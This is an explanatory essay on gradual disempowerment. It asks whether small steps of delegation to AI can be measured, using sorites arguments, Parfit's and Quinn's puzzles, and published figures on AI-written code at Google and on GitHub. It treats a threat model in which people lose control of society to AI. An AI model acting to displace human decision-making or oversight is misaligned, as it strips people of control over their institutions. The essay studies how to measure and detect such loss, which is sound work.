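# Are the steps of delegation to AI measurable? An objection to the argument from imperceptible increments

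## The claim of imperceptible steps and the objection to it

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people could lose their influence over society through many small transfers of work and decisions to artificial intelligence (AI), without a sudden takeover. Delegation to AI means letting an AI system do work or make decisions previously left to people. For example, a bank delegates when it lets software approve loans of up to £1,000. If the bank raises the limit to £1,100, it delegates a little more, and a small increase like this is an increment, or step.

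Some writers hold that people could move by such steps from a society they run to one they do not, without any step looking like the wrong one. A natural objection is that steps like the bank's produce records, and anyone who holds the records can count the loans the software approved last year and this year. If people can measure the steps, it is hard to see why they would fail to notice them.

### The hypothesis

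*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) sets out the hypothesis at length. It gives two reasons why economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well. The first is that people steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking, boycotting companies and choosing what to buy. The second, which the paper considers easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an exception, is that none of these systems can run without people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of gross domestic product (GDP), and payment for labour has taken about 60% for more than a century. Firms have to pay the workers they need, and that pay makes the workers customers whose wishes other firms must meet. Governments that depend on taxes have a reason to keep their taxpayers educated and productive. They also need soldiers and police officers, who can refuse an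 order.

AI could remove that need. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to other work. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to compete across nearly all cognitive work, including the work people would otherwise have moved to. A company that keeps a person checking every decision would be slower and more expensive than a rival that does not. Armies and ministries would face the same comparison with their foreign counterparts. In this account, managers and officials can bring about the final result just by continuing to do what their situation rewards, even if nobody wants that result and no AI system seeks power.

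In the milder outcome, people would stay rich in absolute terms but have less and less say in what the economy produces or what the state does. In the harsher one, they would struggle to obtain land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them. The milder outcome matters more to the question of noticing because, as Kulveit and colleagues point out, growth and apparent prosperity could mask it, leaving the economy looking healthy by traditional measures.

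The paper considers the objection that people would see this coming and stop it. Its answer is more about the difficulty of fixing the problem than the difficulty of noticing it. Pressure in one part of society spreads to others, so a fix in one part can do damage in another. Suppose AI takes over most paid work and the state shares out the proceeds. Citizens then have an income, but the state no longer depends on taxing their earnings, so it has one less reason to listen to them. People could see all of this happening and still fail to agree on a solution.

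Kulveit and colleagues make an argument about incentives and do not try to measure how far the process has gone. Their impression in January 2025 was that people had so far handed over only a few economic choices, in areas such as product recommendation, trading and logistics. They also made the argument in a position paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the main venues for AI research, under the blunter title *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*.

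### Writers who say the steps escape notice

Other texts put more emphasis on the steps. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) applies the hypothesis to armed forces. A commander who compares a human operator with a faster and perhaps cheaper AI system will tend to choose the system, and refusing it may even look irresponsible. Fujimoto and Benz expect the process to be hard to counter because it consists of "subtle decreases in human control", which people might not detect until they have given up authority.

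*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, describes a similar loss in business through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions", each of which saves time or money. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report from the American research institution RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) write that the danger of gradual disempowerment is that "no single change appears catastrophic". By agency they mean people's capacity to shape collective outcomes. In *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), a RAND interview about the work, Boudreaux says that every individual move to delegate "might make perfect sense" although thousands or millions of them add up to a situation in which no human is really deciding anything. He adds that this might not even feel like a loss and could feel like a relief.

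Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, agree that reasonable acts of delegation could together weaken the institutions through which people challenge decisions. But people delegate all the time without harm. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that this weakening becomes permanent disempowerment only if people also permanently lose every realistic means of taking the decisions back.

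These passages make different kinds of claim. Fujimoto and Benz write about detection, and worry that control could decrease without anyone noticing. That is close to what philosophers would call an imperceptible difference, one that a person comparing two states cannot detect, even if an instrument can. Most of the others write about judgement. The manager in *Superintelligence Strategy*, for example, knows that a decision has gone to a machine and approves of it. The objection from counting bears most directly on the claim about detection, and its effect on the claim about judgement is much less clear.

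### The heap

Both claims resemble a very old puzzle. The Megarian philosopher Eubulides, in the fourth century BC, usually gets the credit for the sorites argument, whose name comes from the Greek word for a heap. A sorites argument goes from a clear case to an absurd conclusion by many small steps, each of which seems unable to make a difference. With sand, it runs as follows:

- First premise: a million grains of sand make a heap.
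- Second premise: if some number of grains makes a heap, then one grain fewer still makes a heap.
- Conclusion: a single grain of sand makes a heap.

The conclusion follows from applying the second premise repeatedly. A million grains make a heap, so 999,999 do, so 999,998 do, and so on. After 999,999 removals one grain is left, and by the same reasoning it is still a heap. Each step is ordinary reasoning. Since the first premise is plainly true and the conclusion is plainly false, the second premise is suspect.

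That second premise is the tolerance premise, which in general form states that if a description fits one case, it also fits the next case in the series. The name comes from the philosopher Crispin Wright, who called a word tolerant if very small changes never affect whether it applies. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) explains, the premise is appealing because neighbouring cases are either impossible to tell apart or only slightly different. The encyclopedia also quotes two versions from Dorothy Edgington that concern choices instead of words. A dieter does not care about the difference that one chocolate will make to his weight, and someone with an unwelcome task never minds whether he does it today or tomorrow. Delegation is more like the chocolates than the sand, because somebody decides on every step.

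Suppose people write all the code at a software company and are in control of its software. The tolerance premise says that letting AI write another 0.1% of the code never takes that control away. It follows that after a thousand such steps, when AI writes all the code, the people are still in control.

People who worry about gradual disempowerment reject that conclusion, but they fear that decision-makers will act as if they accepted the tolerance premise. At each step, decision-makers ask whether this one transfer will make them lose control, correctly answer that it won't, and go ahead. The sorites argument is here a model of how they might reason, and the warning is that this reasoning will lead to a bad outcome.

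### The objection in numbered steps

In the objection, a metric is a rule that turns observations into a number by specifying what to count and out of what total. "Lines of code that AI wrote, out of all lines added this month" is a metric, while "how much we rely on AI" is not one yet. Many metrics of delegation give an aggregate share, the percentage of all items in a group, such as trades, hires or lines of code, that somebody attributes to AI. A threshold is a value of a metric at which people think a judgement or a duty changes, as when a company decides to hold a review once AI writes half of its code.

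With these terms the objection is short:

1. The argument that people could lose control through imperceptible steps needs increments of delegation that people cannot tell apart.
2. People can count the shares of trades, hiring decisions and computer code that AI accounts for, and by counting they can tell one increment from the next.
3. Therefore the argument fails.

The objection has some merit. If a company adds ten million lines of code in a year and AI's share of them rises from 40% to 40.1%, no programmer would notice the difference in her own work, but a log of where each line came from would show the 10,000-line increase. The log would also show that the share was 5% three years earlier, which no single step could reveal. Anyone who can see the whole series can ask whether to continue it without waiting for one step to look alarming.

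No author seems to have published the objection in this form, and the writers who warn about small steps do not seem to use the word sorites for them. The objection combines related claims. The closest is "Agency erosion is measurable across domains", a heading in the summary of Moon and Boudreaux's report that introduces metrics from their mathematical model of group decisions. But they do not go on to step 3. In the same summary they say that no single change appears catastrophic and admit that no widely accepted metrics for the erosion exist. They treat the apparent harmlessness of each step as a reason to start measuring. In the RAND interview, Boudreaux lists practical things to measure: how often people override an AI recommendation, how much time they have to decide, and whether the AI handles one task or many.

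Some writers who warn of gradual disempowerment also propose measuring it. Kulveit and colleagues write that a response requires the ability to "detect and quantify it", and they propose metrics for each part of society. For the economy, they suggest AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI systems, and the scale of unsupervised AI spending. For culture, they would compare the amounts of widely consumed content that come from people and from AI. For politics, they mention the complexity of legislation, as a rough indication of whether people can still understand it. *Tracking AI Influence*, a website that presents gradual disempowerment as a danger, already gathers such indicators on a public page. Fujimoto and Benz, who wrote of subtle decreases, hope that methods resembling time-series forecasting or long-running studies might reveal disempowerment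 before the worst effects arrive, once researchers define it more clearly.

So the two sides agree that people can measure a good deal of delegation. They part over what follows from that.

### Does counting remove the problem or move it?

Step 2 involves counting shares, but it is not obvious which shares to count. In an invented case, a company receives 1,000 job applications. An AI system rejects 900 of them, which no person reads, and a manager reads the other 100 and hires ten people. AI decided 0% of the hires, since the manager chose all ten, but it had the last word on 90% of the applications. Both figures are exact and come from the same records, but the records don't determine which one to use when judging whether people still control hiring at this company.

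Part of what happened here is what Boudreaux calls agenda control, where an AI system casts no vote but shapes which options people see. He calls it practically invisible because people never learn which options the system left out. A count of final decisions would miss it.

A measure can also suggest a loss of control that has not happened. The forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* observes that if everyone used AI to write all of their code, they would not necessarily be disempowered in any important sense, and they might be getting more of what they want. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) offers a reason this could be so, since it argues that someone can lose control at a lower, less crucial level without losing it at a higher one. A director who has never written a line of code may still decide what the software is for. In that case, people still run the company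 after the thousand steps of the earlier example, and the share of code written by AI was the wrong thing to measure.

Counting the steps of delegation may solve the problem of imperceptible steps, because people can now see each one. Or it may move the problem to the choice of metric, since people who agree on all the numbers can still disagree about whether anyone has lost control. Choosing a threshold raises the same doubt. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider minimum levels of human participation in areas such as democratic government and military applications, and expect the right level to differ by area. Sienicki and Sienicki represent human agency as a number between 0 and 1, but state that the scale is uncalibrated and has no universal threshold. Kulveit and colleagues list among the open research questions how to distinguish AI that extends people's abilities from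 AI that displaces their influence, and at what point the displacement becomes critical.

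## What counting the steps refutes in a sorites argument

Take again the software company that hands all of its code over to AI in 1,000 steps of 0.1%. Let F(n) stand for the statement that people are still in charge of the company's software after n steps. F(500), for example, is the statement that they are in charge when AI writes half of the code. The sorites argument about delegation then has three lines:

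1. F(0).
2. For every n from 0 to 999, if F(n), then F(n + 1).
3. Therefore, F(1,000).

Line 2 is the tolerance premise. It stands for 1,000 conditionals, from "if people are in charge at 0%, they are in charge at 0.1%" to "if they are in charge at 99.9%, they are in charge at 100%". Applying them in turn to line 1 gives F(1,000).

In *Wang's Paradox* (1975), the philosopher Michael Dummett looked for a fault in this pattern of reasoning. One possibility is that mathematical induction, the rule that leads from lines 1 and 2 to a conclusion about every n, fails for vague words. But giving up the rule doesn't help, because the separate conditionals lead to the same conclusion one at a time. Another option is to refuse to infer B from "A" and "if A, then B", but Dummett calls this a desperate remedy, since the inference is part of what "if" means. The remaining candidate is line 2.

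Rejecting line 2 has its own odd consequence. If people are in charge at 0% and not at 100%, then in standard logic there is some n for which F(n) is true and F(n + 1) is false. For example, people might be in charge at 61.3% but not at 61.4%. Many of the theories in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey try to make this easier to accept. Epistemicists hold that there is such a point but that nobody can find out where it is. Supervaluationists hold that a vague phrase has many acceptable precise meanings. Each meaning puts the last step somewhere, so it is true that there is a last step, but it is not true of any particular step that it is the last. Diana Raffman holds that competent speakers may stop applying a vague word at any of several places, each of them arbitrary.

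None of these theories explains the puzzle as a result of poor counting. According to epistemicism, for example, someone who knew the exact number of grains in a borderline pile would still not know whether it was a heap.

The argument is also harmless if its conclusion is true. Dummett's example is the argument that every number is small, since 0 is small and adding 1 to a small number gives another small number. He points out that if "small" means "smaller than most numbers", the conclusion is true, because any number has only finitely many below it and infinitely many above it. Similarly, if a company's directors still decide what its software is for when AI writes all of it, F(1,000) may be true, in which case there is no paradox. The rest of this section assumes that F(1,000) is false, as people who worry about gradual disempowerment would say of delegation across a whole society.

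### Two reasons to accept the tolerance premise

Someone may accept line 2 because neighbouring cases are impossible to tell apart. They may think that nobody can tell 40% from 40.1%, so nobody could have grounds for describing the two states differently. A separate reason is that neighbouring cases differ only slightly. Someone may think that 0.1% of the code is too little to change who is in charge, whether or not anyone can tell the two states apart.

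Counting the steps refutes the claim that nobody can tell the states apart, because the company's log records 40% and 40.1% as different values. If that claim were the only support for line 2, the objection would succeed.

Counting the steps does not weaken the appeal to smallness. The standard examples of the sorites have always involved things we can count or measure, such as grains of sand or hairs on a head. The Stanford Encyclopedia uses a series of points a millimetre apart, running from the summit of Everest, which is clearly on the mountain, to the valley floor, which clearly isn't. Delia Graff's example in *The Phenomena of Vagueness* (1997) starts with a thin man who weighs 100 pounds. If a thin man always remains thin when he gains an ounce, this man will still be thin after gaining 400 pounds. That takes 6,400 steps of one ounce each, and a good pair of scales would register all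 of them. The scales don't solve the puzzle, because the man's exact weight was never in doubt.

Crispin Wright's *On the Coherence of Vague Predicates* (1975) gives an example in which the observer can see every step without an instrument. A row of coloured patches runs from red to orange, and each patch is just visibly different from the one before. Still, someone who is content to call a patch red will be content to call it red after the smallest change she can see, so the argument still leads to the conclusion that the patch at the orange end is red.

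Wright calls a word tolerant if some amount of change in a quantity is never enough to affect whether the word applies, so his definition doesn't mention perception either. For delegation, the quantity is AI's share of the code and the amount is 0.1%. A person can accept that "in charge" is tolerant in this sense while reading the exact share off a screen.

Wright gives different reasons why different words are tolerant even though people can measure the quantities behind them. People use "heap" for rough judgements made at a glance, and it would be absurd to count the grains when told to pour out a heap of sand. People learn "red" from samples and have to remember what the samples looked like, so a change too slight to remember can't turn a red thing into one that isn't red. With "child" and "adult" the reason is social. Adults have duties that children don't, and Wright thinks it would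 be irrational and unfair to base such a large difference on a single heartbeat's difference in age. People also use these words in explanations. Becoming an adolescent can explain a marked change in someone's behaviour only if it is itself a substantial change.

"In charge" is more like "child" than like "heap". Customers blame and courts fine the people in charge of a company's software, and those people's decisions are supposed to explain why the software is as it is. A further 0.1% of machine-written code looks like a poor reason to move all that responsibility elsewhere. Anyone who finds this convincing will find it just as convincing after seeing the log.

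A lawmaker could draw a line anyway. Dummett mentions the legal definition on which a person becomes an adult at midnight on the morning of their 18th birthday, and a company's board could similarly decide that its people stop being in charge at 60%. The board could then find out by counting when the company had reached that line, but it could not have used the count to choose 60% over 55%.

Wright also considers whether line 2 rests on confusing having no rule to stop saying "in charge" at 61.4% with having a rule to continue. Similarly, if two neighbouring countries have agreed to have a border but not where to put it, it doesn't follow that a traveller who takes one more pace is always still in the first country. Wright replies that the roles of words like "in charge" do require tolerance, so their lack of a precise boundary is not an oversight.

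Even so, he doesn't conclude that the orange patches are red. If the rules for a word included tolerance, nobody could follow them all consistently, yet people use these words without trouble. He infers that people can't simply be following such rules. He compares speakers to public-spirited citizens under a tax law that works partly because people don't exploit its loopholes. By this analogy, a manager who applies line 2 a few times is doing what everyone does, but applying it a thousand times in a row exploits a loophole. This seems to explain what would go wrong in careless delegation better than a failure to count does.

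### Words that depend on how things look

For some words, whether people can tell two things apart matters a great deal. Dummett asks us to imagine a clock whose minute hand jumps forward by a tenth of a degree at the end of each second, and an observer who can see a change of position only if it is at least four tenths of a degree. To this observer, the hand's position after three seconds looks the same as its starting position, and its position after four seconds looks the same as its position after three. But its position after four seconds looks different from its starting position, so "looks the same as" is not transitive.

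People apply some words, such as "red", just by looking. If two patches look exactly alike, it seems confused to call one of them red and the other not. Yet it seems possible to line up patches from red to orange so that each looks exactly like the next. In such a series, line 2 does rest on people's inability to tell neighbours apart, which supports it very strongly. Dummett concludes that the rules for words like "red" are inconsistent, and that people don't notice because they never follow the rules far enough.

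Dummett also describes a remedy. Suppose that everyone carried a colour chart and "red" meant "looks the same as some shade in this part of the chart". People could then use the word consistently, because they would compare each patch with a fixed standard instead of with its neighbour. But Dummett adds that "red" would no longer be a word that people apply just by looking. In the clock example, "the hand looks as if it is still at its starting position" is similarly true at zero, one, two and three seconds and false at four, so there is no puzzle about where it stops being true. A log of AI's share works like the chart, since it lets a company compare this month with a fixed month three years ago. If "in charge" were a word like "red", the objection from counting would therefore have force, but using the log this way would change what "in charge" meant.

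Graff doubts that a chain of patches can run from red-looking to orange-looking with each patch looking the same as the next. Her example has thirty patches, and the argument relies on the premise that if two patches look the same and one looks red, so does the other. She observes that this is not a tolerance premise, because tolerance concerns small differences and this premise concerns patches with no difference in appearance. The premise is close to a truism, so she would sooner deny that such a chain exists. For instance, if an observer sees the patches two at a time, patch 15 may look different beside patch 14 from how it looks beside patch 16, which would break the chain.

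Graff returns to the clock to argue that even a single view of everything at once could not contain such a chain. She imagines an observer who can't distinguish the positions of hands less than 90 degrees apart. The clock has three see-through hands, a red one at twelve o'clock, a yellow one at two and a blue one at four. The yellow hand must look to be in the same place as the red one, so that together they look orange, and in the same place as the blue one, so that together they look green. But the red and blue hands look to be in different places, so the yellow hand would have to look as if it were in two places at once. Graff thinks no such observer is possible. Ordinary people are supposed to differ from this observer only in how fine their vision is, so she concludes that "looks the same as" is transitive for them too.

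Graff says people believe that tiny changes leave things looking the same because something can look different without anyone noticing. She calls this a failure of cognition and not of sight. For example, a friend asks whether she looks different today, and you can't say. She tells you that she has lightened her hair, and now you see that it does look lighter than yesterday. It already looked lighter before she told you.

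Graff defended the same conclusion in a later article, *Phenomenal continua and the sorites* (2001). A reply, *Perceptual indiscriminability* (2004), argues that she misunderstood one assumption in Wright's proof that "looks the same as" is not transitive, and that his other assumption, that human powers of discrimination are finite, is sound. Her conclusion also leaves an awkward choice between saying that people have infinite powers of discrimination and saying that colours never really look as if they change continuously.

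For delegation, it matters more whether "in charge" is a word of this type, and it doesn't seem to be. Imagine two companies in which a manager approves every piece of AI-written code and has never rejected one. At one company a rejection would stop the release, but at the other a settings mistake means the system would release the code anyway. The two offices could seem exactly alike to everyone in them, but only the manager who can stop a release is in charge of what the company releases. Wright says that someone who wondered whether two indistinguishable objects could differ in colour would not have understood colour words. But a good auditor does ask whether two offices that seem alike could differ in who is in charge.

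*Feeling* in charge is different, because it depends on how things seem. A manager who relies on whether this month feels like last month is like the observer who watches the minute hand, and a chart of the past three years would help her. Fujimoto and Benz worry about cases like hers, in which people fail to detect decreases in their control. So the objection from counting is a good answer to one way people might be misled, but it does not affect the argument from smallness.

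### Parfit's harmless torturers

Some famous cases in moral philosophy rest on differences that nobody can perceive. They are useful tests of the objection because everything in them is counted exactly.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines a thousand torturers who each used to inflict severe pain on one victim. Each torturer now instead presses a button that turns the switch once on each of a thousand instruments, one per victim. After all thousand press their buttons, the victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer has made any victim's pain perceptibly worse. Julian Sanchez (2014), in *Harrassment, Racism, & "Harmless Torturers"*, quotes the passage and values it because it seems to apply to so many situations.

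Shelly Kagan (2011) describes the general form of the problem. Many people can perform some kind of act, and the result is bad if enough of them do, but it seems to make no difference whether any one of them does. This is awkward for people who judge acts only by their results, because each person can apparently say that the result would have been the same without them.

Measurement would not remove the torturer's excuse. A meter on each instrument would show every turn of the switch, and a torturer could know that his was the 438th. He could still say that nobody's pain was perceptibly worse because of him, since the meter measures current rather than pain. An industry in which a thousand banks each let software decide a few more loans could be in a similar position. A regulator might know exactly how many loans software decides, while each bank truthfully says that its own few loans did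 not decide who controls lending.

According to the New Statesman (2025), Parfit answers in the book that an action is wrong if it belongs to a set of actions that together are wrong. That would condemn every torturer, however small each contribution. But the philosopher Jeff McMahan, whom the magazine also quotes, says that the solution "is not uncontentious". Turning the dial from zero to 1,000 on a single victim seems worse than turning it from zero to one on each of 1,000 victims, and it is hard to say whether harms add up in a way that would make the two equal.

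In a rough draft called *What We Together Do* (1988), Parfit withdrew his appeal to what people do together and wrote that "the mistake was mine". If he was right to withdraw it, each torturer's own act must explain what that torturer does wrong, so it matters whether one turn of the switch really does nothing to the victims.

### Quinn's self-torturer

Warren Quinn's *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (online edition 2012) describes a case involving only one person. A man agrees to wear a medical device that passes an electric current through his body. It has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000, and the steps between them are too small for him to feel. Each week he may experiment freely with the settings, then either stay where he is or move up by one. He receives $10,000 each time he moves up, but he can never permanently return to a lower setting.

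As White (2017) explains, the man has a reason to move up every time. Setting n + 1 feels no worse to him than setting n, and it comes with another $10,000. But by setting 1,000 he has $10,000,000 and is in so much pain that he would give it all back to turn the device off. His preferences are intransitive because he prefers 1 to 0, 2 to 1 and so on up to 1,000, but also prefers 0 to 1,000.

This man has everything the objection from counting requires. The dial shows exactly where he is, and his weekly experiments tell him how setting 900 feels before he gets there, so he knows more about his future than any company knows about its own. The puzzle remains because no number on the dial gives him a reason to refuse the next $10,000. He is much like the managers in *Superintelligence Strategy*, who see each step clearly and think it sensible.

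The numbers on the dial do help him in another way, because without them he could not make or keep a plan to stop at a particular setting. Quinn's own answer is that standard theories of rational choice need revising, because a reasonable plan can still bind a person when the time comes to act on it, if it correctly foresaw everything that would happen, including the person's later preferences. If the man decides at the start to stop at setting 300, it would be unreasonable to go on to 301 just because he would then like another $10,000. Similarly, a company needs a metric to decide in advance that AI will write no more than 60% of its code, but it must find its reasons for choosing 60% elsewhere.

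### Indirect and repeated comparisons

In *Self torture and group beneficence*, Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy (1997) reply that Quinn's argument is mistaken, and they extend their reply to moral puzzles like Parfit's. They argue that indirect or repeated comparisons can reveal a difference that no single comparison shows. If so, it is a mistake to infer from one comparison that moving up a setting does the self-torturer no harm.

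Dummett takes a test from the philosopher Nelson Goodman that illustrates indirect comparison. Two shades are the same, on this test, only if everything that matches one also matches the other. Suppose that the self-torturer can feel a difference of seven settings but not of six. He feels no difference when he compares setting 10 with setting 11. But when he compares each with setting 4, setting 10 feels the same because it is six settings away, and setting 11 feels worse because it is seven away. He has therefore found a difference between 10 and 11 by comparing both with setting 4.

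Repetition can help in a similar way when a person's answers vary from one occasion to the next. Suppose the man calls the pain unbearable 50% of the time at setting 500 and 51% of the time at setting 501. He would learn almost nothing from one trial at each setting. With about 20,000 trials at each, the gap of one percentage point would be twice its standard error, the usual measure of how far such a gap might vary by chance. He would then have fairly good evidence that the gap was real.

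Dummett gives a reason for caution about Goodman's test. He imagines someone who can distinguish only four positions in the whole field of vision, and shows that the test would still credit this person with as many apparent positions as there are real ones. In that case the test seems to track the physical world more than anyone's experience. A defender of Quinn could say that the comparison with setting 4 similarly reveals a difference in the current rather than in the pain, which is what the man cares about. But the man compares the settings by how much pain he feels. The reply to Quinn therefore has some force against the assumption that he loses nothing by moving up.

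There is also a simpler argument that some steps must hurt. If every setting felt exactly the same as the next, setting 0 would feel the same as setting 1,000, which it plainly doesn't. So some neighbouring settings must feel different, even if he can't tell which by comparing them. A similar argument uses the money he would pay to be rid of the pain. At setting 1,000 he would pay more than $10,000,000, if he had it. That is more than $10,000 per step on average, so at least one step costs him more than he receives for it. This argument assumes that the harms add up, and McMahan's worry about Parfit's answer is partly that they may not.

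If the reply is right, measurement can both number the steps and show that people were wrong to think a step had no effect. Showing this requires measuring what people care about. In Quinn's case that is pain, and for delegation it would be something like what people can still do or decide.

### A measured jump in outcomes

This suggests a stronger version of the objection. Suppose a company worries about whether it could resume its work without AI. It defines this as passing a drill in which every AI system is switched off and the staff must restore at least 90% of normal output within seven days. Let R(n) be the statement that the company would pass the drill after n steps of delegation. R is not vague, because the company either passes or fails.

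Suppose the company passes every drill up to and including the one at which AI writes 62% of its code. The staff restore 95% of normal output at 62%, but only 30% at 62.1%. Then "if R(620), then R(621)" is false. We can see this without a theory of vagueness, and it would be no defense of the step to say that 0.1 percentage points is too little to matter.

An organisation could lose an ability this suddenly if the ability depended on a minimum number of people. Suppose running the old system by hand takes two engineers, and only two still know how. Several of their colleagues could leave without affecting the drill, but if one of the two left, the organisation would fail it.

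Graff (2000), in *Shifting Sands*, points out that the wording of the phrase "are enough grains of coffee for Smith's purposes" does not settle whether it gives rise to a sorites paradox. If Smith wants a pleasantly strong cup, one grain never seems to matter, but if Smith wants to tip a very sensitive balance, one particular grain may do it. A phrase like "enough people to run the system without AI" could turn out to be like the balance case, and we would have to investigate the system to find out.

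Finding a share at which the company starts to fail would not be enough, though, because any precise condition that holds at 0% and fails at 100% must change somewhere in between. Suppose that the output the staff can restore declines evenly, from 100% of normal when AI writes nothing to 0% when it writes everything. The company then passes at step 100, where the staff can restore exactly 90%, and fails at step 101. With a pass mark of 80%, it would first fail at step 201. The step that crosses the mark reduces the output the staff can restore by no more than any other step, and someone who accepted all the earlier steps could reasonably ask what was special about this one. In the case of the sudden fall, the company starts to fail at the same step for any pass mark between 30% and 95%. Varying the pass mark is therefore a good way to test whether the jump comes from the company or from the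 choice of mark.

The objection also needs a premise to connect R with F. To get from a failed drill to a loss of control, it could assume, for instance, that people are not in charge of work they could not take back. Sienicki and Sienicki's account supports something like this, since they make permanent disempowerment depend on losing every realistic means of taking decisions back. The premise isn't obvious, since a hospital's directors are in charge of it even though it cannot work for long without electricity. If the premise holds, the failed drill shows that F(621) is false, but F might have become false earlier for another reason. To place the false conditional exactly between 62% and 62.1%, people would also have to agree that the company's staff were still in charge at 62%.

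To establish such a jump, the company would have to hold real drills, because managers' opinions about what their staff could do are a poor substitute. It would need to set the time limit and the pass mark before seeing any results. It would also have to hold the drills at closely spaced levels of delegation. If it held them only at 60% and 70%, a fall from 95% to 30% could have been spread evenly over the 100 steps between, at 0.65 percentage points each, which is the sort of gradual loss that the tolerance premise relies on. Drills at every whole percentage point would place the fall within ten steps.

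The evidence must come from individual companies, because an average over many companies could hide sudden losses. If 500 companies each lost the ability suddenly but at different shares, the average could still decline smoothly. Each company would also need several drills at each share, because one bad week could make it fail by chance.

A study must also separate the effect of AI's share from the effect of time. A company that reaches 62% in its fifth year of using AI may have lost its skills because five years went by. Comparing companies that reached the same share at different speeds would help, and so would assigning similar departments at random to higher and lower shares.

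Even good evidence might come too late for the company that produced it, because the engineers who could have restored the old system may have left by the time the company fails a drill. Other companies could learn from its experience if the jump comes at a similar share for them. If one company's ability collapses at 62% and another's at 35%, the tolerance premise for R is false at both, but a third company still has little idea where to stop.

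## Counts from records: computer code and trades

The log in the software company example shows who wrote each line of code. Real records are messier, but some companies and platforms keep them and use them to publish AI's share of the work. To calculate that share, they have to decide what counts as AI's work (the numerator), what total to divide it by (the denominator) and whose work to include (the population). Published figures for code in 2026 range from under 1% to 75%, and these decisions account for much of the spread.

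### Google's share of new code

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced in April 2026 that AI generates 75% of the company's new code. The figure was 25% in 2024 and 50% in autumn 2025, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026). Kanchwala (2026), in *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated*, reports Pichai's fuller statement, which includes that engineers approve the code, and adds an intermediate figure of around 30% for 2025.

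Google counted the share of all its new code that an AI system generated and an engineer approved. Pichai did not give the unit, which could be lines or characters. He also did not explain how to count a function that an AI system drafted and an engineer half rewrote. Outsiders cannot work out either point because the records are private.

Such details can change the result a good deal. *AI in software engineering at Google* (2024), by Google's Satish Chandra and Maxim Tabachnyk, reported that AI suggestions supplied 50% of code characters. This is the number of characters engineers accepted from AI suggestions, divided by the sum of those characters and the ones they typed by hand. Pasted text did not count. Pichai's figure for all new code at Google that year was 25%. A reader who put the two figures in one series would conclude that AI's share had halved.

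The approval in Google's figure is a sign-off, meaning a person's formal acceptance of what an AI system has produced. Signing off may involve different work now than it did in 2024. An engineer who accepts a suggested line while typing has usually read it first. Semafor reports that by April 2026 Pichai was calling the work "truly agentic", with engineers supervising autonomous digital teams. A supervisor may approve hundreds of lines at a time. Google's share could therefore stay at 75% for years while its engineers read less and less of the code.

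### Pull requests on GitHub

GitHub is a platform, owned by Microsoft, where developers store code and work on it together. Developers usually change a project there by opening a pull request, a set of proposed changes for somebody to review before they become part of the project. A growing number of pull requests come from AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

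GitHub publishes an annual report on activity on its platform, most recently *Octoverse* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), the report shows that agents wrote the first draft of 17% of pull requests in March 2026 and of more than 40% in September, when there were 110 million pull requests in total. GitHub's activity figures generally cover both private and public projects. The company said that activity picked up around June, as models and agent tools improved, but it did not attribute the increase to any one cause.

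Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, notes that the figure covers only agents GitHub can detect, so the true share may be higher. The figure also counts pull requests, not lines of code. The headline in Constantin (2026), *GitHub Universe*, omits these limits and reports that agents start 40% of pull requests.

An agent's share of a project's pull requests can be very different from its share of the code. Suppose a project receives ten pull requests, two drafted by an agent with 900 lines each and eight written by people with 100 lines each. The agent's share is 20% of the pull requests and 69% of the lines. On GitHub, agents' pull requests seem somewhat broader than others. Rojas reports that 87% of them change more than one file, compared with 79% of the others.

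The agents' share can also rise without people doing less. Agents drafted 110 million pull requests in September, about six times as many as in March, so the March number was about 18 million. If that was 17% of the total, roughly 90 million others had no detected agent. If the share in September was 40%, about 165 million had none. The number of pull requests without a detected agent therefore nearly doubled while their share of the total fell.

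Some of those 165 million probably came from agents that GitHub could not detect. But if people wrote most of them, agents were adding new work to the platform as well as taking over old work. Delegation would then have grown by less than the rise from 17% to 40% suggests, because nobody handed over the new work.

Other counts of activity on GitHub are lower. Amplifying's *Agent Trends* (2026), a tracker of public pull requests, found an agent's mark on 32.5% of a sample that ran to 27 September 2026. The tracker's page on programming languages, *Languages*, gives 19.4% across 32 languages, with 30.6% for Swift and 9% for Java. Some agents work under the developer's own identity and leave no public trace, so the tracker cannot count them.

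The lowest figures come from looking for declarations in commits, the individual saved changes that make up a pull request. Stephen O'Grady of the analyst firm RedMonk examined fifteen large open-source projects in the first half of 2026. He counted commits whose author was a known agent or that named a known AI system as co-author, and found that under 1% qualified. *a year of ai disclosure in critical packages* (2026) reports a figure of 4.13% over the same six months, based on four kinds of declaration instead of two and 5,682 projects that much other software depends on. Because both the projects and the kinds of declaration changed, the two results alone do not show which change made the difference.

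Counting only enthusiasts has the opposite effect. Jellyfish, which sells software for analysing engineering teams' work, holds data on more than 1,300 companies. It reports that agents open 48% of pull requests at the companies it classes as top adopters of AI.

### What developers and managers estimate

Few companies publish a figure like Google's, so surveys ask people to estimate one. In October 2025 the code-checking company Sonar asked developers what percentage of the code they had committed or contributed was "generated or significantly assisted" by AI. The 979 answers averaged 42%, according to Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026). Everyone in the survey had used AI at work within the past year. If a quarter of all developers had not, counting AI's share of their code as zero would lower the average to about 32%.

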